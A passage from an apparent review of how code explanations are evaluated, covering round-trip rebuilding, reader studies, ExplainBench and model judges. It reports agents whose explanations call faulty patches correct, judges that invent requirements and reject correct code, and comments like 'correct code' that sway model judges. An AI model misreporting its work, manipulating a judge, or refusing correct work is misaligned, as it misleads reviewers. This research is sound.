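| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |

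PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 have almost the same round-trip score, but Nano could have rebuilt most of the code it rebuilt correctly without a description. Its own descriptions added only 3.7 points to its score.

Across all seven models, round-trip correctness correlated at 0.96 with the share of problems solved from the human description. Allamanis and colleagues take this as evidence that the score is valid. It is good evidence that the score ranks models by coding ability. But solving a problem from someone else's description does not test whether a model can write a description, so the correlation gives little evidence about whether the score ranks explanations correctly.

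They also tried the method on code edits, which is closer to checking a pull request description. A model described an edit, then applied its own description to the old code. Gemini Pro reproduced the edit exactly in 12.9 per cent of 1,000 cases, compared with 0.5 per cent when the description was just "Edit." Exact matching is strict, since it rejects code that behaves identically but looks different. Text similarity is far too lenient, since the rebuilt code scored 73.7 per cent by BLEU largely because most of the text in an edited file is unchanged.

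### Repeated round trips and faulty code

If the original code has a fault, code rebuilt from an accurate description should have the same fault. For example, "removes negative prices" accurately describes the version of `clean_prices` with `p >= 0`. A function rebuilt from that description would return [0, 5] for the input [0, 5] and fail a test that expects [5]. A score based on passing tests would therefore penalise an accurate description.

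Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoid this by comparing the two programs' outputs with each other. Their *Test Output Match* score is the share of test inputs on which the outputs agree, including the full text of any error message. The two faulty functions would match on [0, 5].

IdentityChain repeats the round trip up to five times, starting from a program that the model wrote itself. After the first program, it replaces each function's name with `func`, so that a name such as `has_close_elements` can't reveal the purpose. In these early tests, GPT-4 solved 74.8 per cent of the problems from a human description, and GPT-3.5 solved 71.8 per cent. But GPT-4 preserved its program's behaviour through one round trip on 84.0 per cent of the problems, and GPT-3.5 on only 56.4 per cent. After five round trips, the figures were 76.1 and 50.3 per cent. A model can do well on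 this test and still write wrong programs, as long as it describes and rebuilds them with the same errors.

Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, wanted the rebuilt programs to behave differently from the originals, because they used the altered programs to find gaps in test suites. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, describe 40 methods from real Python projects and rebuild them from the descriptions, ten times each. Some descriptions were broad, covering only the general purpose, and others were precise. The tests found no difference from the original in 0.25 per cent of the programs rebuilt from broad descriptions and 2 per cent of those rebuilt from precise ones.

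One function puts a space before a comment unless the comment begins with certain punctuation marks. Its description didn't list these marks, so the model chose different ones. But many failures had other causes. About 30 per cent of the rebuilt programs crashed, and Hamidi and colleagues suspect that the model often lacked information about other code in the project that a function depends on. A low pass rate can therefore greatly overstate how much the descriptions left out.

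### Eleven files from a real library

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, applied the round trip to whole files from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Gemini 3.5 Flash described each file and then rebuilt it from the description. For the rebuild, it also had the structure of the surrounding package and a list of the names that the file had to provide. *Fidelity* is the share of the original tests that the new file passes, averaged over three runs. *Density* measures how compact the description is:

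density = tokens in the description / tokens in the code

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. A density above 1 means that the description is longer than the code.

| File | Lines of code | Density | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
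| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The mean fidelity was 0.32. Some descriptions left out an import (a line that loads other code), a constraint (such as a rule that an object must never change), or an exact piece of text that the tests looked for. On the larger files, the new code often had a syntax error or imported something that did not exist. The rest of SymPy loads several of these files before any test can start, so one such error in them brings the score to zero, even if the description conveyed something about the code.

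### Completeness or length

Arman and Molybog conclude that fidelity depends on how complete a description is, not how long. Their most direct evidence comes from a task where an agent had to return five settings that appeared only in the description. When the description included one, three or five of the settings, the agent returned that many correct values. A 38-word description and a 664-word description with the same five settings worked equally well with all three models they tried.

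In a harder version, missing names caused errors that at first seemed to come from the text's length. Agents got every value right from a compact list and none from a long text that described the settings without giving their exact names. When Arman and Molybog added the names, the agents did as well with the long text as with the list.

In the SymPy files, though, fidelity and density had a correlation of 0.88, so descriptions that were longer relative to the code did much better. This is compatible with the finding from the settings task, where the researchers held the facts constant and added filler. In a real file, a description needs more words to state more behaviours, so density is a rough sign of completeness. Density is also relative to the length of the code. The description of `rings` has a density of only 0.22, but it must be several times longer than the description of `contains`,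 because the file is about fifty times longer.

The correlation alone does not show that compression caused the failures. The densest descriptions mostly belong to short files (density and line count correlate at -0.77), which are easier to rebuild for other reasons. File length correlates with fidelity at -0.54, more weakly than density does, so it is probably not the whole explanation. But eleven files from one library, two of them versions of the same file, are too few to separate the causes.

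Comparing different descriptions of the same file is a better test than the correlation. Arman and Molybog had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for writing descriptions, rewarding fidelity and subtracting 0.1 for every 300 words. On three training files, fidelity reached 1.0 and the descriptions then became shorter. On two other files, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0 with fewer words. The new instructions asked for every import, the exact values of constants and the conditions for each error. Many of the failures had occurred because these details were missing. This supports the claim about completeness, although two files are a very small test.

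### When a complete description helps

Arman and Molybog also tested whether these descriptions help an agent fix reported problems in software. When they hid the source file, the agent passed an average of 0.08 of the tests with only the problem report, 0.21 with an ordinary description, and 0.71 with a description from the improved instructions. Three files that had scored zero in the original round trip (`symbol`, `pycode` and `gamma_matrices`) reached 0.95 or more, so the earlier zeros were not inherent to those files.

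The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source code. In the largest comparison, on 58 tasks, the agent solved 33 with the problem report alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 15 tasks from the web framework Django, it solved 9 with the report alone, 8 with a short description and only 4 with a full one. Arman and Molybog think full descriptions prompted the agent to rewrite files that needed only a small change.

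One comparison was meant to check that the set-up could detect a real improvement. In it, notes from related past tasks raised the number solved from 14 to 15 out of 29. One extra task is weak evidence that the set-up could detect an improvement, so the results rule out a large benefit from descriptions more convincingly than a small one.

Even when the code was visible, descriptions helped if they contained information the code did not. In one small program, access rules were supposed to be applied by priority, but the code applied them in the order it received them. An agent had to add a function that respected the priorities. It failed all three attempts with the code alone and succeeded in all three when the description stated the intended rule. The agent also failed when given documentation from another tool, OpenWiki, which correctly reported that the code ignored priorities. The description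 that helped stated what the program should do, so its usefulness is not evidence that it described the code accurately.

### Objections to the round trip

A description can pass by restating the code. "Put each `p` in `prices` that is above 0 into `valid`, sort `valid`, and return `valid[:10]`" would let almost any model rebuild `clean_prices`, but it would hardly help a shopkeeper. Allamanis and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score by copying the code as its description, and that training to maximise the score could encourage this, so they limited descriptions to 128 characters. Arman and Molybog's benchmark uses density for the same purpose. The only description with perfect fidelity in that benchmark was 1.5 times as long as the code.

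Results from student exams show how often recitation passes. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) used the method to grade 6,380 exam answers in which students explained short functions. GPT-4 wrote code from each answer, and the answer passed if the code passed the tests. Agreement with human graders was moderate (kappa = 0.58), and in most disagreements the round trip passed an answer that the graders failed. For example, it passed an answer that described adding up a list and dividing by its length, but the graders wanted students to say that the function finds the average.

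Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, developed a separate check for recitation, in which a model matches each part of an explanation to the lines of code it describes. An explanation that matches the code as a whole counts as high-level, and one that splits into several parts counts as line-by-line. These classifications agreed with human labels 81 per cent of the time. However, recitation is a fault of clarity rather than coverage, and sometimes the reader needs it. Sarsa and colleagues point out that a summary of what faulty code is meant to do will probably hide the fault, while a line-by-line account may help a student find it.

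The opposite problem is that the model may fill in what the description omits. If told only to "sort the prices", most models would choose ascending order, and the rebuilt code would pass. A human reader might make the same guess, so this omission may not matter. Memorization is a bigger problem, because a model that saw SymPy in training might reproduce a file even from a poor description. Arman and Molybog chose files from a benchmark that model developers commonly try to exclude from training data. They found no word-for-word copying, but they accept that some scores may still be too high. The agent scored only 0.08 without a description, which suggests that it could not recall most of the files.

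A good explanation, on the other hand, can score badly if the model rebuilding the code from it is weak. Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored zero on every SymPy file because they invented imports. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model to describe the code and to rebuild it, so their score reflects both skills. Using one strong model for all the rebuilding would make comparisons between explanations fairer, but the scores still wouldn't be an absolute measure of quality. Repeated attempts with the same model may not help much. When Smith and Zilles took the majority result of five attempts, agreement with the human graders stayed at 0.58.

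The model that rebuilds the code also doesn't have the original, which the reader of a pull request can usually see. Some students in Smith and Zilles's study referred to variables by name, which made sense only beside the code, so the method wrongly failed many of their answers.

Finally, a good short summary leaves out detail on purpose. Arman and Molybog ran OpenWiki's documentation for three files through the round trip. It scored 0.00, 0.67 and 0.00, compared with 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for their own descriptions. They found OpenWiki's text clear and readable. In one case, though, it omitted an internal helper function that the tests used directly but that someone only using the library would not need.

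Choosing the tests to suit the reader can reduce this problem. Smith and Zilles suggest that teachers use tests to specify which details and unusual cases a student must mention. For `clean_prices`, a teacher could include a test with twelve valid prices so that students must mention the limit of ten, and leave out the test for an empty list so that they need not mention that case. Existing test suites were not designed for this purpose and can be a poor guide to what matters. When Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of code from projects with working tests, about 40 per cent of the pieces could be deleted without changing any test result. They excluded those pieces because a round trip scored by the same tests could not have shown whether a description left them out.

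## Does a clear explanation help people and models understand the code?

Explanations improve readers' understanding in some experiments but not in others, and readers are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Researchers measure clarity by style (sentence length, vocabulary and readers' ratings of the text) or by effect (what readers can do with the code after reading the explanation).

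### Readability formulas and ratings

The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common measure of style, estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) - 15.59

The accurate explanation of `clean_prices` from the first section has one sentence, 17 words and 25 syllables, so its grade is 8.4. Changing "ascending" to "descending" makes the explanation false without changing the counts or the grade.

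Readability is also a poor guide to completeness. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations*, had three models, all now obsolete, explain five teaching programs in response to 14 different prompts. On a related scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the average for each prompt was between 59 and 68. Two graduate students judged 200 of the explanations. The share they considered complete ranged from 43 to 100 per cent depending on the prompt, but these rates are rough because there were only about 14 explanations per prompt. The prompt asking for a summary of the code produced the least complete explanations, although their readability was typical. Over the whole sample, 93 per cent were correct and 82 per cent complete, but only 58 per cent were free of unnecessary information.

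Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, asked 954 first-year students to rate explanations of three short C functions. Other students had written half of the explanations and GPT-3 the other half. On a five-point scale, GPT-3's explanations averaged 4.12 for being easy to understand and 4.00 for accuracy, while the students' averaged 3.75 and 3.78. These ratings show readers' opinions of the explanations, but the study did not test whether either kind improved understanding. The functions were simple, and students on the course had already explained them in a lab two weeks earlier, so there may have been little left to learn.

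### Testing what readers understand

*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. An explanation's *behavioural value* is its effect on real people's decisions, which researchers can estimate by comparing people who receive the explanation with people who don't. For `clean_prices`, the task might be to predict the output for a list of twelve valid prices. The explanation "Returns the rest in ascending order" could have a negative value, because someone without it might read the code and notice the limit of ten.

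Asking readers whether they understood code is a poor substitute for testing them. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) reused data from 63 students and professional developers who had assessed Java code. The participants said they understood the code in 69.5 per cent of 444 assessments, but answered at least half of the questions about it correctly in only 50.2 per cent. Comments can widen this gap. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites a finding by Börstler and Paech that the presence of comments can make code seem more readable, regardless of their quality.

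### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman and colleagues tested how good and bad comments affect programmers' judgement. They recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and showed each one ten short functions with assertions that a language model had written. Participants judged whether each assertion correctly described the function's behaviour, assuming the function was right. They also rated how complete the assertion was and how confident they felt, on a scale from 0 to 5.

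There were ten experimental conditions, which combined two kinds of assertion with five kinds of comment. The assertion was either correct or incorrect. An incorrect assertion would raise an error on at least one valid result. The comment was exact, over-specified, under-specified, incorrect or absent. With 26 functions, this gave 260 combinations. A comment's quality depended on whether it matched the assertion, not the function. An exact comment on an incorrect assertion therefore accurately described a wrong check, and could have helped a reader notice the mistake.

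One function, `common`, returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. From [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it returns [1]. The incorrect assertion compares this result with [1, 1], which still has the duplicate, so it rejects the right answer. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. The under-specified comment on the correct assertion stated that the result is sorted and that its elements appear in both lists, but not that they are unique.

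The main results come from several different comparisons. An odds ratio below 1 means the first group had lower odds of a right answer than the second.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect assertions | Accuracy | 73.9% and 49.0% (odds ratio 2.94, p < 0.001) |
| Any comment and no comment | Accuracy | No significant difference (p > 0.1) |
| Under-specified and exact comments | Accuracy | Odds ratio 0.58 (p = 0.037) |
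| Under-specified comments and no comment | Accuracy | 54.3% and 62.7% (reported as anecdotal) |
| Under-specified comments and no comment | Confidence | 4.25 and 3.99 out of 5 (p = 0.005) |

Under-specified comments thus lowered accuracy compared with exact comments, and raised confidence compared with no comment. The experiment does not show that they also lowered accuracy compared with no comment. Each kind of comment had about 144 usable judgements, so chance could easily produce the gap between 54.3 per cent accuracy with under-specified comments and 62.7 per cent with no comment.

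The evidence for the drop relative to exact comments is also weak. Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the drop (p = 0.037) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing three kinds of flawed comment with exact ones. The increase in confidence would still be significant after a similar correction.

Kaufman and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that comments would help overall, and were surprised to find that they didn't. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit from good comments. An odds ratio of 0.58 implies an accuracy of roughly 67 per cent with exact comments, a few points above the 62.7 per cent without comments, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Comments also took time to read, with participants averaging about 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and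 between 105 and 115 seconds on one with a comment.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Neither programming experience nor familiarity with language models predicted accuracy. Participants were somewhat better at judging coverage. Their completeness ratings for correct assertions correlated weakly but significantly (0.18) with the share of bugs the assertions could catch.

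To find out how programmers reach these judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud about five functions each, always with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 judgements, participants first read the prose (the function's documentation or the comment) and then used the code to confirm what they expected. Someone who works this way may be less likely to look for behaviour that the prose omits, though the study did not test this. Participants did best when they could match each part of the assertion with a part of the function. Intuition played a role in 12 judgements, including 7 of the 11 that were wrong.

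These results concern assertions about small functions, and each comment described a condition of a line or two visible beside it. A pull request may contain hundreds of lines, so a good explanation could save the reader much more work. A bad one could also do more harm, because the reader is less likely to check it against all the code. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problems worse, but they did not test this.

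### What student readers gain

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested how well people understood the code itself. Twenty computing students each read six pieces of Java code of roughly 30 to 70 lines. For three of them, they could ask Google's Gemini anything. They then took a quiz without Gemini, but with the code still on the screen. Scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 for code read with Gemini and 3.23 for code read without it. Students got full marks on about half of the tasks, which left little room for explanations to help, so the result is weak evidence that explanations are useless.

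White and colleagues also measured mental effort. Students wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and they had to press a button each time. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more of a person's attention. Responses were 11.2 per cent slower in the tasks with Gemini and still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. The students' ratings of their workload did not change significantly. White and colleagues excluded periods of typing, but students still had to think of questions and move between two screens, so the extra effort can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

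About a quarter of the students read Gemini's explanations rather than the code. One said they "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". Another said the long, hard-to-follow text took more time and made them miss important information they would have got from the code. Students who don't read the code can't tell when an explanation of it is false.

Several explanations from different angles might help more than one general account. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 971 first-year students. For each program, one group saw three similar explanations, while the other saw one explanation each of what the code does, the underlying concept and the program's goal. Students answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about each program.

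At least 87 per cent of the multiple-choice answers were right in every group. On the open questions, students with varied explanations did about eight points better for each of the three programs:

| Program | Varied explanations | Similar explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a list | 47.9% | 40.2% |
| Randomising a string | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Counting a character | 70.1% | 62.4% |

The difference was consistent but not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.095). Students' ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly between groups, so they barely seemed to notice it. Every student received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. In each group, between 16 and 22 per cent of students made comments such as that they hadn't read the explanations or hadn't needed them.

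The way a tool presents its explanations may matter more. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers using Ivie answered 90.2 per cent of comprehension questions correctly, while those using a chatbot in the editor answered 65.0 per cent correctly. Both groups had AI help, so this is evidence that short explanations attached to specific code help comprehension more than a separate conversation does. This fits Kaufman and colleagues' finding that people judge best when they can match one part with another.

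### Trust and fluent prose

Good writing can make a wrong answer appealing. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues, who examined model-written answers to questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. The answers often contained errors, but users sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

Higher trust in an AI's recommendations does not always mean more agreement with them, though. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real pull requests, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with review comments and explanations attached to particular lines. Trust was highest with the full explanations, at 3.99 out of 5, but participants agreed with the AI most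 often, in 89.22 per cent of cases, when they had only the review comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have prompted people to question the recommendation. That could be useful when the recommendation is wrong, but agreement with the AI doesn't measure whether the decision was right.

People can also look past fluent writing, at least when they have to judge whether the content is faithful. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), human raters judged narratives of what AI agents had done. For 46 per cent of the narratives produced by a language model alone, raters disagreed outright that the narrative was faithful to the record. Their overall opinion of a narrative correlated at 0.85 with how faithful they thought it was. Reviewers might not notice the same faults in ordinary work, where nobody asks them to score faithfulness.

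### ExplainBench

Experiments with people are too slow to repeat for every new coding agent. *ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reader instead. An agent tries to repair faulty code and explains its patch. The model then answers questions using the explanation, which scores well if the answers are correct.

The questions cover what the faulty code was supposed to do and what effect the patch has. Suppose `clean_prices` contained the faulty condition `p >= 0`, and an agent's patch changed the sort but left this condition alone. One question might ask what the function should return for [0, 5], which is [5], and another what it now returns, which is [0, 5]. A model relying on the explanation "The function now removes zeros, as requested" would get the first right and the second wrong. Separate questions therefore show when an explanation describes the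 request well but the patch badly.

This method resembles the round trip, except that the model answers questions instead of rebuilding the code, and it has two of the same weaknesses. An omission doesn't lower the score if no question covers it, and the model may guess some answers correctly. A fair score would therefore subtract what the model scores without the explanation.

An older method limits another shortcut, in which the explanation reveals the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) trained a student model to imitate a teacher model and measured how much the teacher's explanations improved the student's accuracy. The student received explanations during training but not during the test. The explanations were of a model's predictions, not of code.

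Pan and colleagues found that ExplainBench ranks agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores agents by whether their patches fix real software problems. An agent that writes better patches does not necessarily write better explanations. But rankings can also differ by chance when agents have similar scores, so a different order alone does not show that the two abilities are largely separate.

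Explanations often called a patch correct when it was not. This is the dangerous combination from the first section, where the code is faulty but the explanation matches the request.

Pan and colleagues also built an audit agent, which runs additional tests and uses the results to check and revise the explanation. In the `clean_prices` example, running the patched function on [0, 5] would show that zeros remain, and the audit agent could replace "now removes zeros" with a warning that the function still keeps them. The audit improved the explanations of every agent that Pan and colleagues evaluated. A revised explanation doesn't repair the patch, but it can show that the patch needs more work. The audit can still miss errors on inputs it doesn't try.

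Checking an agent's claims before it submits its code might also improve the code. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers corrected a key false claim in a single message before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the defect linked to that claim in 89.0 per cent of cases, with a median change of 13 lines. These claims came from the agents' working reasoning, not from finished explanations. In a third of the failing patches, the researchers could not trace any defect to a false claim, so checking claims would not have caught those.

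### Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

If a model answers questions correctly because of an explanation, the explanation must contain useful information, but people may still fail to find or use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* distinguishes the best performance any reader could achieve with an explanation from the explanation's actual effect on people. Testing a model reader provides evidence about the best achievable performance.

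Rong and colleagues tested how closely models' understanding of code matches people's. In the simplest test, they gave nine models the same multiple-choice questions as the 63 human participants, classed each piece of code as understood or not understood by the model, and compared the result with the human data. The models did not read explanations, and all nine are now out of date.

GPT-4o's F1 was 72.2 per cent, but a model that counted as understanding all the code would have scored 72.6, because people had understood about 57 per cent of it. In another version of the test, which compared the models' summaries with a stronger model's summary, five of the nine models had exactly that result. ROC-AUC, which is not raised by counting as understanding everything, ranged from 0.47 to 0.59 on the multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 0.5.

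Rong and colleagues conclude that models match professional developers most closely. Much of this apparent match is probably due to professionals understanding more of the code. Several models had an F1 of 86.4 per cent for this group. A model that treated all the code as understood would get the same score if professionals understood about three-quarters of it. The ROC-AUC gives the conclusion some support. In the test based on summaries, it peaked between 0.59 and 0.71 for professionals, depending on the model, but stayed near 0.5 for undergraduates and master's students. These peaks are optimistic, since each one uses the cut-off that gave that model its best result.

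Rong and colleagues also told the models to act as a bachelor's student, a master's student, a PhD student or a senior engineer. This did not reliably bring the models' results closer to those of the corresponding group, so telling a model "You are a beginner" is not a dependable way to test an explanation for beginners.

Length and technical wording also likely affect models and people differently. Extra text did not hurt the models in the settings task from the previous section, while one of White and colleagues' students blamed long text for missed information. The "ordered prefix" explanation of `clean_prices` from the first section would probably let a strong model answer every question about the function, but it would not let a shopkeeper do so.

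## Can a language model judge code and explanation without being swayed by the prose?

Model judges often change their verdict on code when only the prose around it changes, although how much depends on the judge and the task. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering and describe the usual set-up as a function:

judge(type, criteria, item, reference) → (result, reasons, feedback)

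The evaluation type specifies whether the judge scores one item, compares two or ranks several. The criteria are the rubric, and the reference is an optional example answer. The judge returns a score, ranking or choice, often with its reasons and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

For `clean_prices`, the item could be the request, the function and its explanation. The rubric might cover whether the code meets the request, whether the explanation describes the code accurately and whether it includes the important behaviours. A judge that fills in the whole rubric at once will have read the explanation before it grades the code.

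He and colleagues' review lists generated code and code summaries as separate kinds of item for models to judge, with 27 studies of the first and eight of the second. Much of the evidence on how prose sways a judge comes from related set-ups, in which the prose is comments inside the code, explanations of answers to visual questions, or reasons the judge itself must write.

### Comments that change the verdict

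Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether judges react to features that have no effect on what a program does. They took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all the comments, then made six altered versions of every program by adding or changing one of these:

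- a comment with the words "correct code";
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program;
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it;
- two or three comments that misdescribe the task;
- variable names, replaced with random letters;
- a function that the program never uses.

Six models, all now out of date, judged whether each program solved its problem, and all six were susceptible to the comments. The table shows the Python results for four of the models and the two comments with the largest effects.

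| Judge | Wrong code accepted, no comment | Wrong code accepted, "correct code" | Correct code rejected, no comment | Correct code rejected, false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 75.5% |

Across all the judges and languages, false descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points in either direction. Signs of a beginner changed it by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and one unused function by 3.1. Claims of expertise had a small and less consistent effect. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and false descriptions affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini.

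The false descriptions most closely resemble a false explanation. If the correct version of `clean_prices` came with the comment "Returns the average price", the comment would deserve a low mark for accuracy, but the function would still meet the request. A judge that rejected the function would be penalizing the code for an error in the comment.

Judges can also react to harmless changes in the code itself. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* describes a test in which researchers rewrote correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted. The changes did not affect the functions' behaviour; one, for instance, replaced one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21 per cent of the rewritten Java functions and 36 per cent of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be due to ordinary inconsistency rather than the rewrites, because the test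 included only functions that the model had accepted the first time.

### Plausible explanations and the bar for acceptance

Most explanations contain more than the words "correct code". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller explanations in a controlled experiment, using questions about images rather than code. Each of 14 judges received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and only the text that came with the answer changed. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them.

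| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when they saw plain justifications and by 13.8 when they saw written reasoning. Persuasive techniques had no additional effect on average. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation did not cause the drop. Two judges, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

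Because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* the share of correct answers that it rejects. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

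*d′* = *z*(*W*) - *z*(*R*)

*c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that the judge accepts answers more readily. The averages in the table give a *d′* of 0.54 and a *c* of -0.46 with no explanation, and a *d′* of 0.61 and a *c* of -0.84 with a plain justification. With the justification, the judges told answers apart about as well as they did without it, but accepted them more readily.

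The same calculation gives a similar result for Moon and colleagues' Python programs. When the comment "correct code" was present, *c* fell by 0.3 to 0.9 for the four judges in the earlier table, while *d′* rose slightly. A comparison of coding systems could therefore favour a system that explains all its work over one that writes equally good code without explaining it.

The size of the effect may not carry over from images to code. Cai and colleagues' judges did poorly even without explanations, rejecting fewer than half of the wrong answers. A judge that can easily trace a short function has less need to rely on the explanation.

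### Rejecting correct code

Judges also reject correct code, and do so more often when they have to explain their verdicts. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct programs and asked whether each one met its requirement. GPT-4o accepted 52.4 per cent of the HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0 per cent when it also had to explain the verdict, and 11.0 per cent when it had to both explain the verdict and propose a fix for any program it rejected. The other two models' acceptance rates changed much less.

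That experiment contained no faulty code, so it could not show whether the judges had become worse or only stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each correct program with a faulty one and tested five models. On HumanEval, the longest prompt mostly made GPT-4o stricter. Its false rejections of correct code rose from 26.2 to 73.2 per cent, while its false acceptances of faulty code fell from 2.4 per cent to zero.

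Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the five models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1 per cent, they invented a requirement. For example, a model judging `clean_prices` might object that the function should raise an error for an empty list, although nobody asked for that.

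Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts and six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. He also checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. These are the average shares of correct programs that the judges rejected:

| Study and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix | Increase in points |
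|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, labels after an audit | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag, labels after case-by-case review | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The last two rows also include Java versions of the HumanEval problems. The labels needed checking because the original test code for MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, never ran its assertions, so any program that loaded would pass. MBPP's 533 pairs also came from only 91 distinct requirements, so one mislabelled program could count several times. Even after the audit, Farrag found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs, and some of the judges' "false" rejections had been right. But the figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because he looked hardest for defects in programs that the judges had rejected.

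The replication confirms the direction of the effect. All six models rejected more of the audited correct programs when they had to explain and fix. Rejections rose by a factor of 1.37 to 1.51, depending on the scoring, similar to the factor of 1.45 in the original study.

The replication does not reproduce the large absolute increase. Farrag had decided in advance that a rise of five points would matter in practice. According to the audited results, the true rise could be above or below five points, but according to the reviewed labels it is below. The replication also cannot show why the newer rates are lower, because the models, system prompts and sampling settings all changed together. Stronger models may be less affected, as the increase was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

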